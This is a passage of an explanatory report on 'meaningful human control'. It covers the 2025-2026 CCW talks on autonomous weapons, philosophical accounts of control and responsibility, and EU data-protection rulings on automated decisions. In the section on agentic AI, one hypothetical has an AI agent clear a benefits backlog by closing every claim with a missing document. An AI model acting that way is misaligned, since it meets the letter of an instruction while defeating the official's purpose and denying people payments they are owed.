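She might not be able to. Because of the "and/or", a timer that destroys the drone after forty minutes would satisfy the deactivation clause, even if she had no radio contact with the drone. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a special role in promoting humanitarian law, told the final session of the GGE that the measures set no thresholds, such as a maximum area or time. The "geographical scope" could therefore be a valley or a whole province.

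Even so, these measures are far more concrete than the principles of 2019. An investigator could check afterwards what limits the commander had set on the area, time and number of attacks, and whether the drone had kept to them. The text also deals with problems familiar from civilian software. Box IV calls for training, realistic tests and measures to mitigate automation bias "as much as possible", and Box V calls for interfaces that people can understand.

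Pakistan explained the difference between judgement and control in September 2025. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean weekly Hankyoreh 21, summarises Pakistan's proposal. Judgement means deciding questions such as whether a target is lawful, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive and whether the attacker has taken feasible steps to reduce it. Control is the ability to act on those decisions by starting an attack, stopping it or changing its method or target. The commander exercises judgement when she decides that a village is too close to the radars, and control when she moves the boundary of the search area away from it. If she could not move the boundary, her judgement would have no effect, even if it were correct.

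### A dispute over one adjective

The final session ran from 31 August to 4 September 2026. The chair had circulated a draft report in July, based on the rolling text, and treaty supporters mostly asked states not to change it. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC called the draft a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiating a treaty. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that the number of states holding that view rose from 42 in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later.

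During the session, the chair proposed replacing "human judgement and control" with "control and human judgement". The United Nations transcript *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) contains the argument that followed, though the UN produces these transcripts by speech recognition and does not treat them as official records.

Israel supported the change. Its delegate said the old phrase, read as a single concept, could suggest ongoing human control over the weapon while it operates, whereas people can exercise judgement through design, mission planning and the decision to activate. The United Kingdom also supported it, because the controls that keep a weapon lawful include technical restrictions on the weapon as well as human mechanisms.

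Pakistan objected that people take control measures just as they make judgements. Its delegate said of setting an area or a time limit, "There is no other actor who would do these things". If the text calls only judgement "human", a reader may conclude that a machine can supply the control. Norway was "very skeptical" for similar reasons but would accept the new word order if the rest of the text made the human role clear. Human Rights Watch also asked, in its statement to the session, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), that "human" apply to both words.

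The word "human" mattered more than the order of "control" and "judgement". In a briefing note on an earlier version, Article 36 (2025) quoted the phrase as "context-appropriate human control and judgement", where "human" applies to both nouns. The 2026 wording also puts "control" first, but "human" no longer clearly applies to "control".

The chair tried to make up for this in the next sentence, which stated that human beings exercise such control "directly or indirectly, provided they determine" that the use will comply with the law. Few delegations were satisfied. Israel read the sentence as requiring a human determination for each use and wanted to delete that part. Pakistan, by contrast, feared that a good-faith determination before launch would count as control even if people could do little afterwards. Norway pointed out that the law requires attackers to take constant care and to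 reassess when circumstances change, which a single decision before launch may not satisfy.

Ireland proposed that people must keep "the capacity to give effect to that judgment" for as long as the weapon is operating. This would come close to what Article 36 had asked for in 2013. Singapore replied that the requirement was impossible to meet in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and a person could not usefully intervene. Norway answered that the wording would not require constant control, only that someone be able to apply a judgement to the weapon at the point when the law requires one.

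Norway's answer meets most of Singapore's objection. A crew whose weapon fires at incoming missiles must make a judgement when it switches the system on, and again if a civilian aircraft is due to enter the area, but not in the two seconds before each shot. The proposal would be harder to apply to the radar drone that flies out of radio range, because the commander could reach a new judgement but have no way to act on it.

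The ICRC took a position between these two camps, saying that humanitarian law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself. The distinction is useful because landmines and guided missiles can both be hard to command once released, and the law has long judged them by their effects and whom they hit.

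### What the report of 4 September 2026 kept and cut

The meeting adopted its report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, late on the last evening. At the end of the afternoon the chair had recommended that the meeting "stop the clock", a diplomatic device for finishing on time, and the report is dated Friday 4 September. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP story in The Express Tribune, dated the agreement to Saturday.

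The new description of the weapons, in paragraph 25, resembles the old one. As quoted in Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), on the law blog EJIL: Talk!, it covers any combination of weapons and other components that can find, choose and attack a target with lethal results without a human operator intervening. Sari calls the wording a mixed success. Because it depends on what a combination can do, a sensor or analysis program that merely could contribute to an autonomous attack might count as part of the weapon, and states might then have to review its legality.

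The inverted phrase, "control and human judgment", prevailed in the wording on human involvement. A week later, the chair presented the report to a preparatory meeting and said it included a requirement of control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the international law applicable in armed conflict, with details of how people exercise them. The transcript of that meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, once gives the phrase as "controlling human judgment", which would mean something different, but has the correct wording later in the same sentence. Türkiye's delegate also used "control and human judgment" on the day of adoption.

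Hankyoreh 21 compared the report, which became public on 14 September, with the June 2026 draft and found that several of the draft's safeguards were missing. Some of them had been in the text since at least December 2025.

| Provision missing from the final report | In the December 2025 text? | Objection or reason during the talks |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on use where people cannot anticipate and limit the effects as the law requires | Yes | Israel: the law requires a reasonable assessment of expected harm, not foresight of the weapon's effects. United States: another provision already covers it |
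| Limit on the number of autonomous engagements | Yes | The broader term "scale of operation" covers it |
| Human authorisation before mission parameters change | Yes, as "human intervention" | Israel: lawful updates can take place within limits set in advance |
| Rule against making or transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully | Yes | Chair: some states rejected "shall", and "should" would weaken existing duties |
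| Review of later changes to targeting functions | Yes | None reported |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | No, added in 2026 | Russia, India and Israel: the meaning of some of the terms is unclear |

The loss of the first provision is the most serious because the other measures depend on it. Limiting a drone's area and flying time does little good if nobody can predict what it will do there. Austria said that the ban had long been in the text without objection and fully reflected existing law. If Austria is right about the law, commanders still have the same duty, and the report has lost only a reminder of it. But Israel's objection shows that states disagree about what the duty is, and the report no longer helps to settle that disagreement.

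The objection to the terms in the last row was weaker. A representative of the University of Nottingham told the session that engineers in AI and robotics already use them, and offered definitions. Traceability, for example, means recording and preserving a system's inputs, outputs and behaviour so that someone can reconstruct them. Türkiye said that absolute predictability was unrealistic for systems that learn, and Pakistan replied that nobody was asking for it. The chair still had these terms in his draft on 3 September and had added explanations to try to keep them, according to that day's United Nations transcript, but they were gone by the end of the next day.

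The clause on mission parameters may have survived in some form. Hours before adoption, Türkiye recorded its understanding that one subparagraph did not rule out autonomous functions "within mission parameters previously authorized by a human being". Some restriction on changing those parameters was therefore still under discussion. The delegations either deleted it that evening or kept a version without the requirement Hankyoreh 21 looked for, that a human make or approve the change.

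Austria later complained that a few delegations had proposed "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute. The consensus rule favours this tactic, because states that had worked on a text for three years would rather lose a paragraph on the last evening than lose the report, and states willing to go without a report could use this. The states that wanted more still saw some value in the outcome. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that the final text did not fully reflect the progress made but was a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

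### Türkiye's reservation and the law that already exists

Before the adoption, Türkiye explained the terms on which it would join the consensus. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate said that references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL" (international humanitarian law) and should not be read as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Türkiye also rejected the idea that the GGE's work should lead to a treaty, and asked for its statement to go on the record.

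Although one state's statement does not change the text or bind the others, this one is hard to dismiss as an outlier. Israel had said during the session that judgement and control are not "a standalone rule of IHL" but possible means of complying with the rules. Canada, which was more sympathetic to human control, did not see the listed measures as existing or cumulative obligations. France and Portugal had reminded delegates that they were not negotiating a treaty.

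Even the ICRC regarded control over a weapon's effects as a consequence of existing rules, not a new standard. In its view, those rules require people who use weapons to anticipate, direct and limit their effects. Türkiye and the ICRC could therefore agree that the report creates no new duty and still disagree about what a commander must do. For the ICRC, a commander who cannot foresee what her drone will attack is already breaking the law. Israel holds that she complies if her assessment is reasonable given the information she has, even when the weapon remains hard to predict.

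### The Review Conference of November 2026

The GGE's report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November. Treaty supporters hoped for a mandate to begin negotiations, but the conference did not agree on one, according to the legal news service Jurist. It gave the GGE two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. The choice between a binding protocol and a non-binding framework will wait until the drafting is finished, and the GGE is to recommend one of the two.

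The main positions had changed little in a decade.

The United States preferred non-binding norms to treaty prohibitions. This is consistent with its directive, under which the Department of Defense sets requirements for its own forces and can change them.

Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons. At the preparatory meeting in September, it had called human control "an important element" in complying with that law, but said that states should decide its forms and methods themselves. Russia thus accepts human control in words but rejects any common test of whether a state exercises it. Reuters reported that Russian opposition weakened the final outcome (*'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years*, The News International, 2026).

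**The states seeking a treaty** backed Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, which wanted a binding protocol under the CCW. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument or open to negotiating one. If all 98 are parties to the CCW, they are a clear majority of its members, but under the consensus rule a majority cannot start negotiations. One diplomat from this camp told Reuters the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

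The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate negotiating mandate and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force. In its August working paper, it also proposed a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because it found it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not put civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers at serious risk. It warned that police forces might acquire them too. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on the ICRC's law blog on 3 December, argued again for this ban.

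For attacks on objects, the ICRC wanted to limit autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, radars and warships. A tank's military nature does not change, but a civilian bus that becomes a lawful target while it carries troops may be carrying schoolchildren again by the time the weapon reaches it. The ICRC cites the December 2025 text as an earlier source for this limit, but that text uses the looser term "military objects", which might include the bus. By July 2026, the draft no longer contained even this looser restriction.

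These two proposals rely less on human vigilance than others in the debate. A ban on targeting people would apply no matter how carefully a commander exercised her judgement. It would also be easier to verify, since an inspector could examine what a weapon's sensors and software are built to detect. The ICRC described this to the GGE as a layered approach, which first rules out the systems over which people would find it hardest to exercise judgement and control, then restricts the rest.

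### Whether the GGE ever adopted the phrase

The GGE neither defined nor adopted "meaningful human control". The 2019 principles refer to human responsibility and human-machine interaction. The drafts of 2024 to 2026 replaced "meaningful" with "context-appropriate", and the September 2026 report refers to "control and human judgement", which leaves it unclear whether the control is human. The states that objected to the phrase in the early years never had to accept it.

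The GGE did produce a partial account of how people can control something that acts without them. Most delegations came to agree that control can be indirect, that people can exercise it before an attack as well as during one, and that the usual means are limits on targets, time and area. This account falls short of a standard, and several states insist that the limits are optional. But it is more specific than the original slogan, and a public agency could adapt such limits for its own software.

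Treaty supporters can propose the phrase "meaningful human control" again when the GGE resumes work in 2027. Until then, its authority rests on the support of the ICRC, the campaigners and many governments, because the CCW's parties have not agreed to it as a rule. A lawyer who wants to apply it to weapons, or to benefit claims, will have to use other sources to establish what it requires.

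## Philosophical accounts of meaningful human control

Diplomats in Geneva never defined "meaningful human control", but scholars have tried to. Security analysts looked at what soldiers do when they control a weapon, while philosophers asked what kind of control makes a person responsible for a machine's actions.

### Three elements drawn from existing weapons

In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, a CNAS working paper, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) started from weapons already in use without much controversy. A pilot who fires a missile at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers, and may have only seconds to decide. At least 30 countries had defences that shoot down incoming rockets without anyone approving each shot. People set the rules of engagement for these systems, switch them on and can switch them off.

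Horowitz and Scharre argued that a definition excluding all this would describe a kind of control that has hardly ever existed in war. They rejected a proposal from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics, that commanders must have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area. Soldiers have lacked that since the invention of the catapult. Instead, they found three elements common to the accepted cases:

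- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their action is lawful.
- Developers have designed and tested the weapon, and operators have had the training, to make control effective.

Like Article 36, Horowitz and Scharre hold that an operator who fires by reflex lacks meaningful control, but they do not require one person to know everything. A pilot who bombs a pre-planned target relies on the lawyers and staff who chose it, and each of them is responsible for their own part.

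This method derives its elements from accepted practice, so it is unlikely to show that any of that practice is wrong, even if some of it is. In an April 2015 statement, CNAS offered these ideas as a way to understand control over weapons that are not autonomous, and took no position on whether states should adopt the concept.

### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) takes its idea of control from the philosophy of free will. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued that people are responsible for an action if they have "guidance control" over it. The mechanism that produces the decision must respond to reasons, so that in a broad range of circumstances, a strong enough reason to act differently would lead the person to do so. The mechanism must also be the person's own. An agoraphobic who sees someone in trouble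 outside and cannot leave the house fails the first test, and a victim of brainwashing fails the second. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin passes the second test, because she knows she is relying on chance and cannot blame the coin.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous system as part of the mechanism through which people decide and act. This turns Fischer and Ravizza's tests into two conditions:

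- **Tracking:** the system must "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many layers of software and equipment lie between a person and the effects.
- **Tracing:** at least one person who helps to design, program, operate or deploy the system must (a) understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects its use may have, and (b) understand, or be in a position to understand, that others "may have legitimate moral reactions" towards them because of those effects and their own role.

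The term "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a person knows something only if she would believe it if it were true and would not believe it if it were false. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It made no mistakes, but only because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow, and it would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf.

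A good record therefore does not prove tracking, which depends on what the system would do if the facts were different. A fraud score that flags people who move house often might perform well for years and still flag a woman who keeps moving to escape a violent partner. The system must also respond to people's reasons. If a commander would call off an attack on learning that the people at the target were children, the system must be able to detect children and not attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not require perfect reliability, and they accept that the reliability needed varies with the purpose.

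Tracing deals with people who were not in control at the moment of harm. A drunk driver may be incapable of steering when he hits someone, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink. In an organisation, responsibility may trace back to someone else, such as an engineer or a manager.

Parts (a) and (b) must be true of the same person at the same time. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept this responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. No single person has both parts of the necessary understanding, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that the weapon is outside meaningful human control, even though nobody intended to misuse it.

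### Control without an operator

Neither condition requires anyone to watch the system or approve what it does. The system may track the reasons of a designer or a legislator, and the person who understands it may never see it in operation. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a driverless car that cannot cope safely with pedestrians could still be under meaningful human control if planners gave it a separate lane. They also deny that being "in the loop" is enough, since a person may have too little information or too few options to influence what matters.

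Software that pays a heating allowance to everyone over 70, exactly as the legislature intended, could be under meaningful human control even if no official reviews the payments, provided that someone understands the software and accepts responsibility for it. A caseworker who approves 200 benefit suspensions a day might not provide that control if the score they are based on depends on the wrong facts, or if nobody responsible for the score understands it.

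This is not a defence of autonomous weapons. The legal scholar Mark Roorda had argued that NATO's targeting procedures could keep such weapons under control even if nobody took part in the attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agreed that control can work at a distance, but doubted that commanders could assess everything the procedures would require them to, from the robustness of the software to the risk of enemy tampering. They also thought that the robots of 2018 could not track the reasons that the law of war requires.

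Meaningful human control does not guarantee good behaviour. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that her weapon cannot comply with the law of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. In their view, this attack satisfies both of their conditions for meaningful human control, because the weapon responds to her reasons, even though they are bad, and she is clearly to blame.

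The example exposes a weakness in the tracking condition: the result depends on who decides which reasons are "relevant". When Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven judge autonomous weapons in general, the relevant reasons are those of the law, but here they are the commander's. They admit that people with different values may disagree about whether a system meets the condition. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) likewise observes that tracking is not value-neutral.

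### Four properties for designers

An engineer cannot build "responsiveness to relevant moral reasons" without knowing whose reasons count and how software would recognise them. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, a group at Delft that included van den Hoven, therefore proposed four properties that a design team could work towards:

1. The system has an explicit "moral operational design domain", and the software stays within it. Carmakers already specify the roads and weather in which a car may drive itself. This property adds the situations in which a system ought, or ought not, to operate.
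2. People and software have compatible representations of the task and of each other's abilities and limits.
3. People have the ability and authority they need to act on their responsibility.
4. Explicit links connect the software's actions to the decisions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

One example is a hiring tool that scores recorded video interviews by facial expression, word choice and tone of voice. The second property would require employers, applicants and the software to use the same concept of "competence", which is difficult because a skill such as teamwork means different things in different jobs.

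The third property relies on an ordering proposed by Flemisch and colleagues:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

Nobody should have authority over a task they are unable to perform, or responsibility for a task they have no authority over. A manager who has the final say on hiring but only signs off on the software's recommendations has more authority than ability, so making her fully responsible would break this rule.

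The fourth property requires links in both directions. Someone who makes a morally significant decision about the system must know at the time that they are responsible for it, and anyone investigating a harmful outcome must be able to find the decisions that led to it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this may demand more than the original tracing condition. The fourth property requires a log of decisions about design, use and policy, whereas Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven required only a person with the right understanding.

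An auditor could check whether such a log exists, but the moral domain is much harder to check. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues expect its boundaries to stay blurred because people disagree about morality and much of it is hard to measure. They say no yes-or-no test can establish whether software has stayed within those boundaries.

### The argument from responsibility gaps

Much of this work responds to a problem that Andreas Matthias described in 2004. He argued that with machines that learn, "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them, in a passage quoted by *The Start Button Problem* (2025). Robert Sparrow extended the argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. Matthias saw a dilemma: society must give up either learning machines or human responsibility for what they do. Supporters of meaningful human control hope to keep both, and their argument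 has four steps:

1. When an outcome is serious, someone must answer for it.
2. People can answer only for what they control.
3. Autonomous systems take control away from the people who make and use them.
4. So designers and users must build control into these systems.

In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) reject the first step. They argue that some harms are blameless and that, when blame is appropriate, it falls indirectly on designers, manufacturers or regulators.

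One reply is that blame is only one form of responsibility. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), separate culpability from moral accountability, public accountability and the active responsibility to prevent harm. An official who did nothing blameworthy may still owe an explanation. *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* examines how victims can make sense of what has happened to them. *Responsibility gaps and technology* traces the disagreement to an older one about how much weight to give "reactive attitudes", such as resentment. The reply is convincing in public administration even if that dispute remains unsettled, because an authority that stops someone's income owes her reasons whether or not anyone was at fault.

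The second step seems to conflict with ordinary practice, since employers often pay for harm their employees cause. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) lists a philosophical version of this idea, Goetze's "vicarious responsibility", among the proposed solutions to the gap. It also cites evidence from Noh that laypeople spread responsibility across networks of humans and AI. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concede that some legal liability requires only a causal connection. But criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention and opportunity, and they argue that assigning it without these would be unfair and hard to enforce in court. The second step therefore holds for punishment but not for compensation.

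People often adopt technology to gain control, but the same technology creates risks that they can hardly control. *Responsibility beyond Control* (van de Poel and Sand) calls this a paradox. *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (Wood, 2026) argues that people can exercise control in advance. For example, an anti-tank weapon may be unable to distinguish a tank from a bulldozer, but whoever deploys it can keep it away from building sites and farmland. Wood adds that someone who fires a gun blindly into the air still controls the gun, but is using it with gross negligence.

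This works for weapons whose behaviour people can predict well enough to set sensible limits. Wood explicitly excludes systems that keep learning after deployment. Matthias's concern was learning machines, so Wood's argument limits the third step but does not refute it.

Even if all three premises are true, building in control may not close the gap. Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, imagines a trained, well-informed operator who deploys a tested and largely predictable weapon, which then does something unforeseen that seriously violates the law of war. Someone was in control, but nobody acted wilfully, so nobody is liable under international criminal law. Crootof proposes "war torts" to deter such violations and compensate the victims. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can answer that tracing is also supposed to ensure that someone is able and motivated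 to prevent the harm, not only to find someone to blame afterwards. The argument is more convincing as a case that control helps prevent harm than as a case that someone will always be culpable.

Some philosophers who reject the idea of a responsibility gap still see a need for control. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp argue that the real problem is whether a machine's risks are morally acceptable. In their later paper *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) call the responsibility gap incoherent and instead describe a "control gap", a mismatch between the causal control an agent exercises and the moral control it should have or emulate. They propose a "duty of moral control" in response. Veluwenkamp's *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) is more conciliatory and divides the concept of a responsibility gap into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

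### Too many meanings, or usefully few

The philosopher Scott Robbins examines each word in "meaningful human control". "Meaningful" may describe the person, who must be competent, or the control, or the things in life that people should decide for themselves. The "human" may be the designer, the operator, the government or the person whom the system affects. "Human" may also mean only "human-like". Robbins reads the tracking condition this way, because software that responded properly to moral reasons could satisfy it without a person taking part in the decision. "Control" may apply to training data, inputs, outputs or the settings in which anyone may use the system.

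These demands can conflict. For example, giving caseworkers more freedom to override a rule leaves the legislators who wrote it with less control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deliberately leave open which person and which reasons matter, so that the choice can vary with the setting. This answers the charge of confusion, but nobody can use their account to judge whether control is meaningful until someone has made those choices.

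Robbins illustrates the problem of control without knowledge with the case of Eyal Weizman, who lost his permission to travel to the United States without a visa after an algorithm flagged him as a security threat. The official handling the case could not check the flag because he or she did not know the reason for it. The official told Weizman that finding out would require 15 years of detailed travel history.

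Crootof is more tolerant of vagueness. States can all support the phrase even if one thinks it requires a person to approve every action, another thinks a power of veto is enough, and a third requires nothing beyond the original programming. She points out that international law often develops this way. States accepted a right to life while disagreeing about abortion and capital punishment, and they can work out the details later through practice. More precise definitions may only shift the dispute to their own terms. Under Horowitz and Scharre's elements, states would argue about what counts as "sufficient information" or "proper training".

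She does set an "interpretive floor", under which no reading of meaningful human control should weaken the existing protections of the law of war. For example, a commander should not have to choose a bomber with a pilot over a guided missile that would endanger fewer civilians just because the bomber involves more human control. This protects civilians from a bad definition but leaves the term undefined, and the benefits of that vagueness depend on states eventually agreeing on a meaning.

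Other critics ask what control is for, which must be known before anyone can tell how much control is enough. Horowitz and Scharre asked what the requirement would add if a weapon already complied with every rule of war. They found that one school of thought treats control as a way of ensuring compliance, while another treats it as an independent principle that could make an otherwise lawful weapon illegal. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, find that even the requirement's supporters have not settled its content. They themselves want a human to prevent harmful malfunctions, to be accountable for violations, and to ensure that machines do not make decisions about life, physical integrity and property. An automatic cut-off might do the first better than a person, but it could do neither of the others.

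### New accounts from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has applied the tracking and tracing conditions to new fields. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) adapts them to scientific research and treats control as a matter of degree. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combines data on drivers' behaviour in partly automated vehicles with questionnaires and qualitative findings, to examine how objective measures of control relate to drivers' own sense of it. The comparison is useful because drivers could feel in control when they are not.

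*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) revises the tracking condition for AI agents. An agent may respond perfectly to a person's immediate reasons and still fail to serve their more distant ones. For example, if an official tells an agent to clear a backlog of benefit claims, it might close every claim with a missing document, even though the official's further purpose was to pay people what they were owed.

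The same work discusses the view that a system must track the reasons people ought to act on, not merely the reasons they do act on. This view would avoid the awkward result about the unlawful attack, because the commander's reasons would no longer count. But it would also imply that her weapon was outside meaningful human control, even though she used it deliberately and got the result she wanted.

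Wood would drop the tracking condition. A thermostat set to 72°F does not respond to a visitor's medical need for a warmer room, yet its owner controls it and is at fault if he forgets to change it. The example is not decisive, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to respond only to relevant reasons, and the visitor's health may not be relevant to a thermostat. Wood instead asks whether a system extends the user's will, which it does if the user knows it well enough to predict roughly what it will do and to limit it accordingly.

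Wood contrasts such "will-extending" systems with "will-offloading" ones, to which people hand over their judgement. The main example is military decision support. Someone who deploys an autonomous weapon has to think in advance about targets, bystanders and limits, whereas an analyst who receives a recommendation starts from the machine's answer and may defer to it. In that case, Wood argues, the analyst controls nothing, even if a human formally makes every decision to strike. A weapon that nobody can recall may therefore be under more meaningful control than software that only gives advice. Wood does not think decision support must have this effect, because design and training can also make users better judges of the information.

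## Meaningful human intervention in data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". Whether this rule covers a decision depends on what the human contributed, which is a practical problem when an official formally makes the decision but always defers to the software. Regulators and courts have therefore had to work out when a person's involvement counts.

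### What Article 22 restricts

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Suspending a benefit clearly has such an effect. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. A benefits agency has no contract with its claimants, and people who need the money are hardly free to refuse consent, so in practice the agency needs a law that authorises the automation. Recital 71 mentions monitoring fraud and tax evasion as a possible purpose of such a law.

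Even when an exception applies, the person keeps some safeguards. Where the exception is based on a contract or consent, Article 22(3) requires at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express a point of view and to contest the decision.

Human involvement therefore matters at two stages. If an official takes a real part in the decision, Article 22 does not apply. If no official does, but an exception permits the automation, the claimant can ask for a person to intervene afterwards. The phrase "meaningful human intervention" usually refers to the first stage, although regulators apply much the same standard to the second. A separate directive sets a similar rule for police forces and prosecutors.

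### The regulators' test

The text of Article 22 does not require human involvement to be "meaningful". Recital 71 gives the example of an online credit application refused "without any human intervention", which could suggest that any intervention is enough to avoid the rule. *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, a note by the London barristers' chambers Cloisters, observes that the word "solely" has long been a concern.

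The EU's data protection authorities rejected the literal reading in guidelines adopted in October 2017 and revised in February 2018. Under the guidelines, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. Oversight has to be more than a token gesture. The person overseeing the decision needs the authority and competence to change it, and should consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles without influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated.

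A caseworker who needs her manager's permission to reject a fraud score would probably fail this test because she lacks authority. So would one who sees the score but not the claimant's file, because she cannot consider the relevant data. The AI Act also requires an agency to appoint overseers with competence and authority, but under the GDPR these qualities help determine whether the agency may take the decision in this way at all.

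The guidelines do not specify how long a review should take or how often a reviewer should disagree with the software. They are not binding, though the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) has cited them.

### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

The CJEU first ruled on the scope of Article 22 in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA estimates how likely people are to repay a loan by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics. A lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked how SCHUFA had scored her, it told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

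The Court held that Article 22(1) applies when there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. It interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. The second condition was met because SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically. For the third, the Court relied on the German court's finding that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". It concluded that producing the score was itself an automated decision because lenders drew strongly on it.

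The Court treated the score itself as the decision, so it did not have to examine what the banks' loan officers did. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* concludes that, in practice, the humans at the banks made no difference because they followed the score almost every time. But Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, points out that the score counted as a decision because of that factual finding. A score that lenders treated as one consideration among several might not count as a decision.

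The Court was also concerned about a gap in protection. If the bank alone had made a decision, SCHUFA would not have owed OQ an explanation, and the bank could not have given her one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

Under the judgment, Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so a public authority's decision can breach it even if the person affected never invokes it. The judgment also requires a national law that authorises automated decisions to give people at least the rights to human intervention, to express their views and to challenge the decision, although Article 22(3) does not expressly require this for decisions authorised by law.

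Suppose a benefits agency buys fraud scores from a company, and its caseworkers suspend payment in almost every case the company flags. Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, the company is making automated decisions, and adding more caseworkers would not change that. The position is less clear if the agency calculates the scores itself. The Court was concerned about circumvention in a situation with three parties, whereas a single agency holds both the score and the file and could explain both. The score could still play the "determining role" that the Court found decisive, but the judgment leaves this open.

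The ruling is also in tension with the regulators' test. A caseworker might read every file carefully, have full authority to reject the score, and still agree with it in 97 cases out of 100 because the score is good. Her involvement is meaningful under the guidelines. Yet the score leads to a suspension in almost all cases, which was the fact that counted against SCHUFA. One way to reconcile the two is to interpret "draws strongly" causally, so that it depends on whether she would have suspended the payment without the score. That seems the better reading, but how often she agrees with the score doesn't show what she would have done without it.

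### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: an explanation the person can use

People subject to an Article 22 decision are also entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU explained what this means in February 2025, in case C-203/22. According to the Court, an Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Yet the information Dun & Bradstreet later gave her suggested that her credit standing was very good.

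The Court held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be sufficient, because neither is concise and intelligible. It might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. A benefit claimant, for example, could be told that the software would not have flagged her if she had moved house once in the past year instead of three times.

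The Court compared the word "meaningful" across language versions of the provision. The Dutch version uses a word for "useful", the Romanian "relevant" and the Spanish "significant", while the English and German terms can refer both to how intelligible the information is and to how valuable it is. The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so the information must satisfy all of them. This interpretation concerns information and not human intervention, but it shows that a court can give "meaningful" a workable definition by asking what the person needs the information for, which in this case was to contest the decision.

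Trade secrets do not automatically override this right. A company that wants to withhold information must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in the individual case. The Court therefore ruled out an Austrian provision that excluded access as a rule when trade secrets were at stake.

A reviewer needs an explanation as much as the claimant does. The US official who could not tell Eyal Weizman why an algorithm had flagged him lacked the information needed to correct the flag, whatever authority they had.

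### Passenger data: rules for the reviewer

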